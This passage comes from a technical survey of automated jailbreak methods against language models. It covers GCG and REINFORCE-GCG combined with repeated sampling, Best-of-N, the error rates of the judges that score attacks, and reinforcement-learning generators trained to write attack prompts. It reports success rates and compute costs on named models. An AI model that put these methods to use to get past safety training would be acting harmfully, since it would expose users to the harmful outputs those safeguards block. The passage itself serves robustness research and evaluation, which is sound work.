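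Beyer and colleagues found that moving compute from optimisation to sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs. The most efficient way to match the harmfulness of the standard attacks was usually to run far fewer steps and sample 100 to 200 responses, which reduced compute by a factor of up to 100. For higher levels of harm, the best number of responses was close to 500, the most they tried. It made little difference whether they sampled all the responses at the end, spread them over the whole run or concentrated them on the last few prompts. These savings are somewhat optimistic because they chose the best combinations of steps and responses afterwards, using the same data.

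The table gives success rates in percent at a temperature of 0.7. The last column is for the original request without any attack.

| Target model | GCG, 1 response | GCG, 50 responses | REINFORCE-GCG, 1 response | REINFORCE-GCG, 50 responses | No attack, 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25 | 73 | 37 | 84 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 65 | 37 | 68 | 61 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3 | 12 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
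| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 6 | 37 | 12 | 54 | 9 |

Sampling 50 responses instead of one helped both attacks about equally, adding between 9 and 47 points for REINFORCE-GCG and between 9 and 48 for GCG. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 responses takes about an eighth of the compute of one REINFORCE-GCG step.

On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling a thousand responses to the unchanged request succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 37% for a single response after 250 steps of REINFORCE-GCG, and took about 1% of the compute. But on the deeply aligned Llama 2, the same sampling succeeded only 9% of the time, while REINFORCE-GCG with 50 responses reached 54%. When a model almost never complies with the plain request, the attacker has to improve the prompt before sampling is worthwhile.

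REINFORCE-GCG beats GCG in every row of the table, but its steps take about four times as much compute, and its lead depends on which GCG results it is compared with. In a separate comparison of loss functions, Beyer and colleagues report that ordinary GCG with 50 responses reached 87%, 79%, 11% and 52% on the same four models. REINFORCE-GCG is behind those figures on the first two models and only two points ahead on the others.

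### Fewer refusals, but equally harmful answers

To find out why sampling worked so well, Beyer and colleagues tracked the harmfulness scores of responses during an attack. The scores fell into two or three clusters: refusals below 0.1, compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers between about 0.3 and 0.5, and harmful answers above 0.5. Some harmful answers appeared early in the search, and the distribution changed relatively little afterwards.

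Several attacks hardly improved their prompts. AutoDAN's later prompts were better than its first one only on the model with circuit breakers, and BEAST's only on Llama 3.1 8B. PAIR's prompts improved a little, but much of its success probably comes from trying a new response at each step. GCG's prompts improved consistently, mainly because the model refused less often. The share of non-refusals that were harmful stayed almost constant, except on the deeply aligned Llama 2.

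One can write the probability of a harmful response as

$$p = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

Suppose that 30% of non-refusals are harmful and that an attack raises the share of non-refusals from 10% to 60%. Then $p$ rises from 0.03 to 0.18. A single response is still usually not harmful, but at least one of 50 responses is almost certain to be. Even at the original 3%, the chance of at least one harmful response in 50 is already 78%.

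REINFORCE-GCG's curves closely followed those of GCG, although one would expect it to raise the second factor too, since its reward depends on harm and not just on agreement. Beyer and colleagues first suspected a mismatch between the two judges, but they got similar results when they reran the attack with StrongREJECT supplying the rewards, and they have no explanation. The seed's minimum reward may be part of the reason, because it encourages agreement much as a fixed target does.

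### More responses, more chances for the judge to be wrong

Repeated sampling also gives a judge more opportunities to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 50 harmless responses have a 39% chance of producing at least one false success.

Beyer and colleagues had two people label 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The judge was correct on 59% of those from standard runs with one greedy response, and on 54% in the most doubtful cases, where it had flagged just one of many sampled responses. After correcting for these errors, they estimated REINFORCE-GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B at 29% with one response and 66% with 50. The correction is smaller for 50 responses because a successful run usually has several flagged responses, and only one of them has to be correctly flagged.

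Two problems make these corrected rates less reliable. For a single response, the correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, so 37% should become 22%. The reported rate is instead 29%, which implies a precision of about 79%, as do most of the other corrected single-response rates. For 50 responses, the argument works only if the judge's mistakes are fairly independent. On some requests, the judge may flag the same kind of harmless answer every time, and ten flagged responses are then little better evidence than one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which several judges nearly always agreed and were consistently wrong.

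In one comparison in the same paper, Best-of-N, which relies on sampling, had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, which helps with the judge's occasional mistakes but not its systematic ones.

### Mean reward and the best of n responses

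With a judge that gives 0 or 1, the mean reward that REINFORCE maximises is the probability $p$ that a single response is harmful. Geisler and colleagues chose the mean because it leads to a simple estimator and is easy to interpret, and they note that other statistics of the distribution would also be possible. A tester who draws $n$ independent responses and keeps the worst one cares about a different quantity:

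$$P(\text{at least one harmful}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

For a single request, this doesn't change which prompt is better, because the formula always increases with $p$. The gradients agree as well. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, use the identity

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^n\big] = n(1-p)^{n-1}\,\nabla p$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is never negative, so both gradients point the same way, and GCG would shortlist the same tokens with either. But the value of raising $p$ further depends on how many responses the attacker draws. Raising $p$ from 0.05 to 0.9 makes a large difference with one response, but with 100 responses it raises the chance of success only from 0.994 to 1.

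The two objectives can disagree when one averages over several requests, either to compare attacks on a test set or to find one suffix that works for all of them. Suppose two suffixes have the following probabilities of a harmful response:

| Request | Suffix A, 1 response | Suffix B, 1 response | Suffix A, 100 responses | Suffix B, 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
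| 2 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

Suffix A is far better for a single response, but suffix B overtakes it at 14 responses and is far better at 100. Suffix A works very well on two requests, so extra attempts add almost nothing there, and it hardly works on the other two.

The gradients differ for the same reason. At suffix A with $n = 100$, the factor $n(1-p)^{n-1}$ is about 91 for requests 3 and 4 and practically zero for requests 1 and 2. An attack that targeted the best of 100 responses would therefore optimise almost entirely for the two difficult requests, even if this made the suffix worse on the easy ones. Barakat and colleagues studied this effect in training, where prompts share the model's weights just as the requests here share a suffix. They show that optimising for the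 best of $k$ responses can lower the success rate of a single response when the updates that help difficult prompts harm the others.

REINFORCE can also optimize the best-of-$k$ objective. According to *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), any policy-gradient method can do this by transforming its rewards. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives a version that multiplies the gradient of each successful response by the estimated chance that $k-1$ other responses all fail. With four responses and $k = 2$, a lone success gets a weight of 1, three successes get 1/3 each, and four successes get 0. If all four responses fail, the gradient is still zero, so this doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards.

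Beyer and colleagues tried a different objective for repeated sampling that needs neither a target response nor a judge. It maximises the entropy of the model's first token, making that token as unpredictable as possible so that the responses vary more. They ran GCG with this objective and with the usual affirmative response on Llama 3.1 8B. After 250 steps, the entropy objective succeeded less often with one response (29% against 37%) but more often with 50 (84% against 79%). With only 100 requests, these gaps could be due to chance. The difference was clearer after five steps, when the entropy objective reached 64% with 50 responses and the affirmative response reached 46%. The entropy objective did worse on the model with circuit breakers, so variety alone isn't always enough.

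### How many responses to draw per prompt

An attacker who can make new prompts at almost no cost still has to decide how many responses to sample from each. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, worked this out for a version of Best-of-N that makes $N$ random variations of a request and samples $M$ responses to each. The model has to process every new prompt once before it can respond, but it can reuse that work for all $M$ responses. If processing a prompt costs $r$ times as much as generating a response, the total cost is

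$$C = N(r + M)$$

Sampling more responses per prompt spreads the compute used to process the prompt over more attempts, but responses to the same prompt tend to fail together. Suppose each response to half of all prompt variations succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, and the other half never work. One response to each of two variations succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. Two responses to the same variation succeed at least once with probability $1 - \tfrac12(0.8^2 + 1) = 0.18$.

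To balance the two effects, Biroli defines $R(M) = -\log \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^M\big]$, where the average is over variations of one request. The chance that the whole attack fails is $e^{-N R(M)}$. For a fixed total cost, the best $M$ is therefore the one that maximises $R(M)/(r+M)$. With values fitted to Qwen2.5 3B, the results are:

| Processing cost $r$, in responses | Best number of responses per prompt |
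|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 9.1 |

Below about $r = 0.05$, a single response per prompt is best. The exact numbers depend on how often variations succeed, and therefore on the judge. Biroli mainly used Granite Guardian as the judge, and a blind human check found that only 14% of the responses it flagged on this model were harmful.

Biroli's model assumes that variations are independent, so it doesn't cover attacks like GCG, where each prompt builds on the previous one. But it does suggest why Beyer and colleagues found it worthwhile to sample so many responses. If a GCG step is treated as prompt processing that takes as much compute as 92 responses, the same formula gives an optimum of roughly 60 responses per prompt. For a REINFORCE-GCG step, which takes as much compute as 392 responses, it gives roughly 170. These estimates are rough, but they show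 that the more compute an attacker puts into a prompt, the more responses it makes sense to sample from it.

### Why the mean still matters

The mean reward is still needed to measure robustness, because success over many responses can be almost equally likely for a prompt that rarely produces harm and one that often does. With 500 responses, a prompt that produces harm with probability $p = 0.01$ per response succeeds at least once 99.3% of the time, and a prompt with $p = 0.5$ practically always does.

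Whether success in a single response matters more than success across many depends on how people use the model. A failure with a probability of 0.01 will happen regularly if millions of people use the model, so a developer needs to know about it. But someone who can't recognise a correct answer gains little from a hundred responses of which one is harmful and accurate. An attacker may also have few attempts, because an agent may read a malicious instruction hidden in a web page only once, and repeated requests to a deployed system can attract attention. Barakat and colleagues make a similar case for single-response success in ordinary applications, where time and money are limited and there may be no reliable way to check the answers.

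It is unfair to compare one attack's success rate over many attempts with another's on a single attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The new attack had 392 attempts per request, eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, while GCG had one. A request with at least a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time or more. They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B, close to the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Some of those requests were barely harmful, which inflates both figures, but an attack that gets many attempts should at least beat plain resampling.

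*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox that includes REINFORCE-GCG, records the compute for finding a prompt separately from the compute for sampling responses. Researchers can therefore report success for one response and for many, along with the compute used in each case.

The number of responses sampled per request can change which model looks safer. With one response, REINFORCE-GCG succeeded on 37% of requests for both Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 84% for Gemma and 68% for Llama. Beyer and colleagues attribute such differences to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severe failures, which a test with a single response will usually miss.

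## Learning a distribution over prompts

Repeated sampling needs only the target model's text output, but GCG and its REINFORCE version still use gradients through the target to find prompts. An attacker can avoid those gradients by using REINFORCE to learn a distribution over prompts.

### A table of probabilities for each position

For a table that picks the token at each position independently, the score function is easy to derive. Let $\theta_v$ be the logit of token $v$ at one position, so that its log-probability is

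$$\log p_v = \theta_v - \log \sum_u e^{\theta_u}$$

Differentiating the last term with respect to $\theta_w$ gives $p_w$. The score function is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \log p_v}{\partial \theta_w} = \mathbb{1}[w = v] - p_w$$

The score at each position is the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to that position's logits, which equals the token's one-hot vector minus the vector of probabilities. The same reward multiplies the scores at all positions, as it does for the tokens of a response.

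Suppose a position has four candidate tokens, A to D, each with a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.25. The attacker draws A, B, B and C, and the target's responses earn rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 0. Token B succeeded once and failed once because the responses are random too. The leave-one-out weights are 1 for the success and −1/3 for each failure. With a step size of 6, which is large enough to make the changes visible, one update gives:

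| Token | Old probability | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | −0.083 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.083 | −0.5 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The attacker never tried D, and D's logit doesn't change because the weights add up to zero, so the $-p_w$ terms cancel. Without a baseline, D would have had the same negative gradient as A and C.

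*Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* uses this kind of table to tune prompts for ordinary tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Its method, BDPL, usually learns 50 tokens to put before the input. It subtracts the mean loss of all $K$ sampled prompts from each prompt's loss and divides the sum of the gradient terms by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which is algebraically equal to the leave-one-out estimator. It updates the probabilities instead of the logits, then projects them back to a valid distribution, much as PGD does with its relaxed prompt.

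With this choice, the score of a sampled token is $1/p$, so sampling a rare token can cause a very large update. This may be partly why BDPL became unstable, and sometimes diverged, with large vocabularies. BDPL limited the list to between 50 and 200 candidates and each task to 8,000 calls to the model. If every call tested a new prompt, each of 100 equally likely tokens would appear about 80 times at a given position, which would be impossible with a full vocabulary.

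Within those limits, BDPL averaged 45.8 over eleven tasks on the language model RoBERTa-large, compared with 40.8 for AutoPrompt, which uses the model's gradients. The BDPL paper attributes this to gradient-based methods overfitting the 16 training examples per class. With more data, the gradient-based methods outperformed BDPL. An attack on a single request has no such training set, so BDPL's advantage may not carry over.

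### Training a language model to write the prompts

Unlike a table, a language model can make each word's probability depend on the words before it. It can also take the request as input, so one trained generator can serve many requests. The parameters $\phi$ are now the generator's weights, and the score function is the gradient of the log-probability the generator assigned to the prompt it generated.

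In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) learned a distribution over prompts using Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. One copy, the generator, wrote questions, and another, set up as a chatbot, answered them. A smaller classifier estimated the probability $r$ that the answer was offensive. The generator's reward was $-\log(1-r)$, which is 0.7 at $r = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $r = 0.99$.

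They trained the generator with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a method derived from REINFORCE that uses a learned value function as its baseline. To save memory, they had the value function share most of its weights with the generator and froze the first 64 of the 80 layers. Training still required 128 TPU v3 machines, with an effective batch size of only 16.

The loss also penalized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's starting point. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this penalty as common practice for keeping prompts close to natural language. Perez and colleagues also wanted it to stop the generator from collapsing to a single successful question. They weighted the penalty by $\alpha$ and the A2C loss by $1-\alpha$, and tried three values of $\alpha$. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap, so higher values mean less diversity.

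| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher without training | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Gopher fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
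| Paid human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, the generator was about as successful and nearly as varied as the human adversaries. At 0.3 it succeeded three times as often, 42.3% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A developer who saw only this success rate would learn that the chatbot has a serious weakness, but not whether it has others.

### Why the prompts become alike

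The loss of diversity follows from the objective. An expected reward is an average over prompts, so the way to maximise it is to put all the probability on the best prompt. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues make the same point about training samplers with a final reward and no entropy term. A penalty of strength $\beta$ on the KL divergence from the starting distribution $q_0$ changes the optimum to

$$q^*(x) \propto q_0(x)\,e^{\bar R(x)/\beta}$$

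where $\bar R(x)$ is the average reward of prompt $x$. In Perez and colleagues' loss, $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$ if the penalty adds up over the tokens. Compare a question with a reward of 4.6 and an equally natural one with a reward of 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the better question would be about 850 times as likely as the other. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it would be about 36,000 times as likely. The real factors depend on how the implementation scales the two terms, but the exponential shows why such a small change in the weight matters so much.

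Researchers have tried to preserve diversity by rewarding it directly, but this does not reliably prevent collapse. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the diversity term from its reward, the generator collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) found that a diversity reward helped in one configuration but made training collapse completely in the configuration that had been the best. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that REINFORCE collapsed badly and that a novelty bonus helped only slightly.

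Another approach is to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of searching for the best one. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) does this with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), but notes that it can be hard to make attacks both successful and diverse because the results depend on temperature settings. In the *Active Attacks* comparison, a GFlowNet's prompts also ended up in a single category of harm.

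In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in a more recent system. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter generator, varying only how they controlled entropy, the unpredictability of the next token.

| Entropy control | ASR (%) | Self-BLEU | Average distance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
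| Rebalanced token updates | 83.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus lowered ASR by about ten points and mostly varied the prompts' wording. They still relied on a narrow set of framings, which suggests that token-level randomness doesn't produce different strategies.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained a target model to resist the generator. The ASR against that model fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks written by people. They suggest that the generator's narrow range may explain the difference.

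### Noise from the prompt and noise from the response

When the target model is the policy, differences between its responses are what the gradient learns from. When the prompt is the sample, $\phi$ affects only the choice of prompt, and the randomness of the response is pure noise. For a single request, the variance of the reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\bar R(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)\big]$$

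The first part comes from differences between prompts and the second from differences between responses to the same prompt. If half the prompts succeed with probability 0.1 and the other half with 0.5, the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the prompts and 0.17 from the responses. About four fifths of the variation in the rewards is therefore unrelated to which prompt is better. *p1* found a similar imbalance when optimising system prompts for competition mathematics.

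Averaging the rewards of $M$ responses to each prompt reduces the second part to $0.17/M$, but leaves less compute for trying other prompts. If preparing and learning from a prompt costs $r$ times as much as getting one response, and scores are of similar size, the noise for a fixed budget is lowest at

$$M = \sqrt{r \times \frac{0.17}{0.04}}$$

This is about 2 for $r = 1$. If prompts cost almost nothing, a single response to each is best.

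The noise can also speed up the loss of diversity, because the generator may settle on a mediocre prompt that happened to succeed early. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) say that unstable rewards accelerate collapse in this kind of training. To counter this, they compare prompts in pairs and mask out unreliable comparisons.

### Why group baselines are common

Perez and colleagues gave their generator the same instruction every time. Recent generators train on many requests of varying difficulty, which adds a third source of variation. Suppose prompts succeed 90% of the time on one request and 10% on another. With a shared baseline of 0.5, the mean squared weight is 0.25 for both requests. Subtracting each request's own mean instead reduces it by 64%, to 0.09.

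GRPO estimates that mean from several prompts for the same request, so it doesn't need a learned value function. Bullwinkel and colleagues use groups of eight for single-message attacks, and Padmakumar and colleagues use groups of five.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one prompt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four succeed, the weights are 1 and −1. This rescaling makes rare successes count for more, but it also amplifies meaningless differences. If all eight prompts fail, one with a score of 0.002 and the rest with 0.001, they get the same weights as one real success and seven failures, apart from the effect of a small constant in the denominator. Because the update sums gradients from several requests, a group that contains only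 noise can count as much as an informative one. Such rescaling is harmless in GCG. *Red-Bandit* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps the group baseline but removes biases related to difficulty and response length. It also drops the KL penalty to save compute.

Groups in which all the rewards are equal still contribute nothing, but what the generator learns from other requests may help with those.

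Denser rewards also help. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model as a generator that initially succeeded on only 0.5% of HarmBench requests. At that rate, 96% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. Their judge gives graded scores, and additional rewards are based on the prompt itself and the generator's reasoning, so the generator can improve before it has any successes. After 200 training steps, its success rate was 71.0%.

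### Queries instead of gradients

Bullwinkel and colleagues could train their generators against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is available only through an API. Their 14-billion-parameter generator succeeded on 79.5% of HarmBench requests with one message, up from 33.0% before training, and on 91.0% with up to five messages. GPT-4.1 also supplied the training rewards, but HarmBench's judge determined the final success rates, so the generator wasn't trained on rewards from the judge used to evaluate it.

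Avoiding the backward pass lets an attack run on models whose gradients are unavailable, but it saves little compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the estimated total for a GCG step on large models changes by only about 1% if a backward pass is assumed to take two or four times as much compute as a forward pass, instead of three, because most of the total goes to evaluating candidates.

Padmakumar and colleagues used fewer queries in a full pass through their training data (an epoch) than a standard GCG run uses on one request. They trained on 36,220 inputs with five prompts each, so an epoch took about 181,000 queries. The GCG run takes 500 × 512 = 256,000 queries according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which counts every candidate as a query.

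These queries take more compute, though, because the target has to write a response instead of computing the probability of a short, known one. Processing a prompt and generating 256 tokens takes about eleven times as many operations as evaluating one GCG candidate, according to Beyer and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, 181,000 queries would take about as many operations as eight GCG runs. Training also includes writing the prompts, judging the responses and updating the generator. An epoch took Padmakumar and colleagues about 15 hours on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or about 240 GPU-hours.

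### When training pays off

The cost of training is the same however many requests the generator later serves. Let $C_{\text{train}}$ be that cost, $c_{\text{gen}}$ the cost of using the generator on one request, and $c_{\text{opt}}$ the cost of optimising a prompt for one request from scratch. The generator is cheaper overall if the number of requests $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{opt}} - c_{\text{gen}}}$$

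The following example is illustrative because it combines compute figures from experiments with different target models. The training compute comes from Padmakumar and colleagues, whose best generator needed three epochs, and the optimisation compute comes from Geisler and colleagues' timings for 500 steps on an H100. The example assumes that using the generator takes one GPU-minute per request.

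| Per-request attack | GPU time per request | Break-even after one epoch (240 GPU-hours) | Break-even after three epochs (720 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 11 minutes | about 1,460 requests | about 4,390 requests |
| REINFORCE-GCG, fastest steps | 22 minutes | about 700 requests | about 2,090 requests |
| REINFORCE-GCG, slowest steps | 110 minutes | about 130 requests | about 400 requests |

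For the 200 standard HarmBench requests, training would save compute only against the slowest version of REINFORCE-GCG, and only with a single epoch. A smaller training run would change this. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained for 200 steps on four A100 GPUs. If each step covered four requests with eight prompts each, the run used 6,400 prompts, a fortieth of the queries in one GCG run. They don't report how long it took, and GPU time wouldn't include what they paid for GPT-4.1.

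The formula also assumes equal success rates. Comparing compute per success requires multiplying $c_{\text{opt}}$ by the ratio of the generator's ASR to the per-request attack's ASR. If the generator succeeds half as often as the per-request attack, the break-even point in the last row rises from 400 requests to 800.

Only requests on which the generator works should count toward $n$. Padmakumar and colleagues' training raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 33.9% to 85% for the kinds of goals in the training data, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% for new kinds. The gain on new kinds may be an underestimate, because some of those goals had a success rate of zero when the generated instructions didn't match what the automatic checks looked for. For some new goals, success peaked before the third epoch, and training past that point used more compute and made the generator less general.

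Reusing a trained generator on other target models can spread its training compute over more attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter generator, without further training, on three models it had never queried. With one message per request, it succeeded on 61.0% of HarmBench requests for Llama 3.1 8B, 67.5% for Phi-4-mini and 68.5% for Gemma 2 9B.
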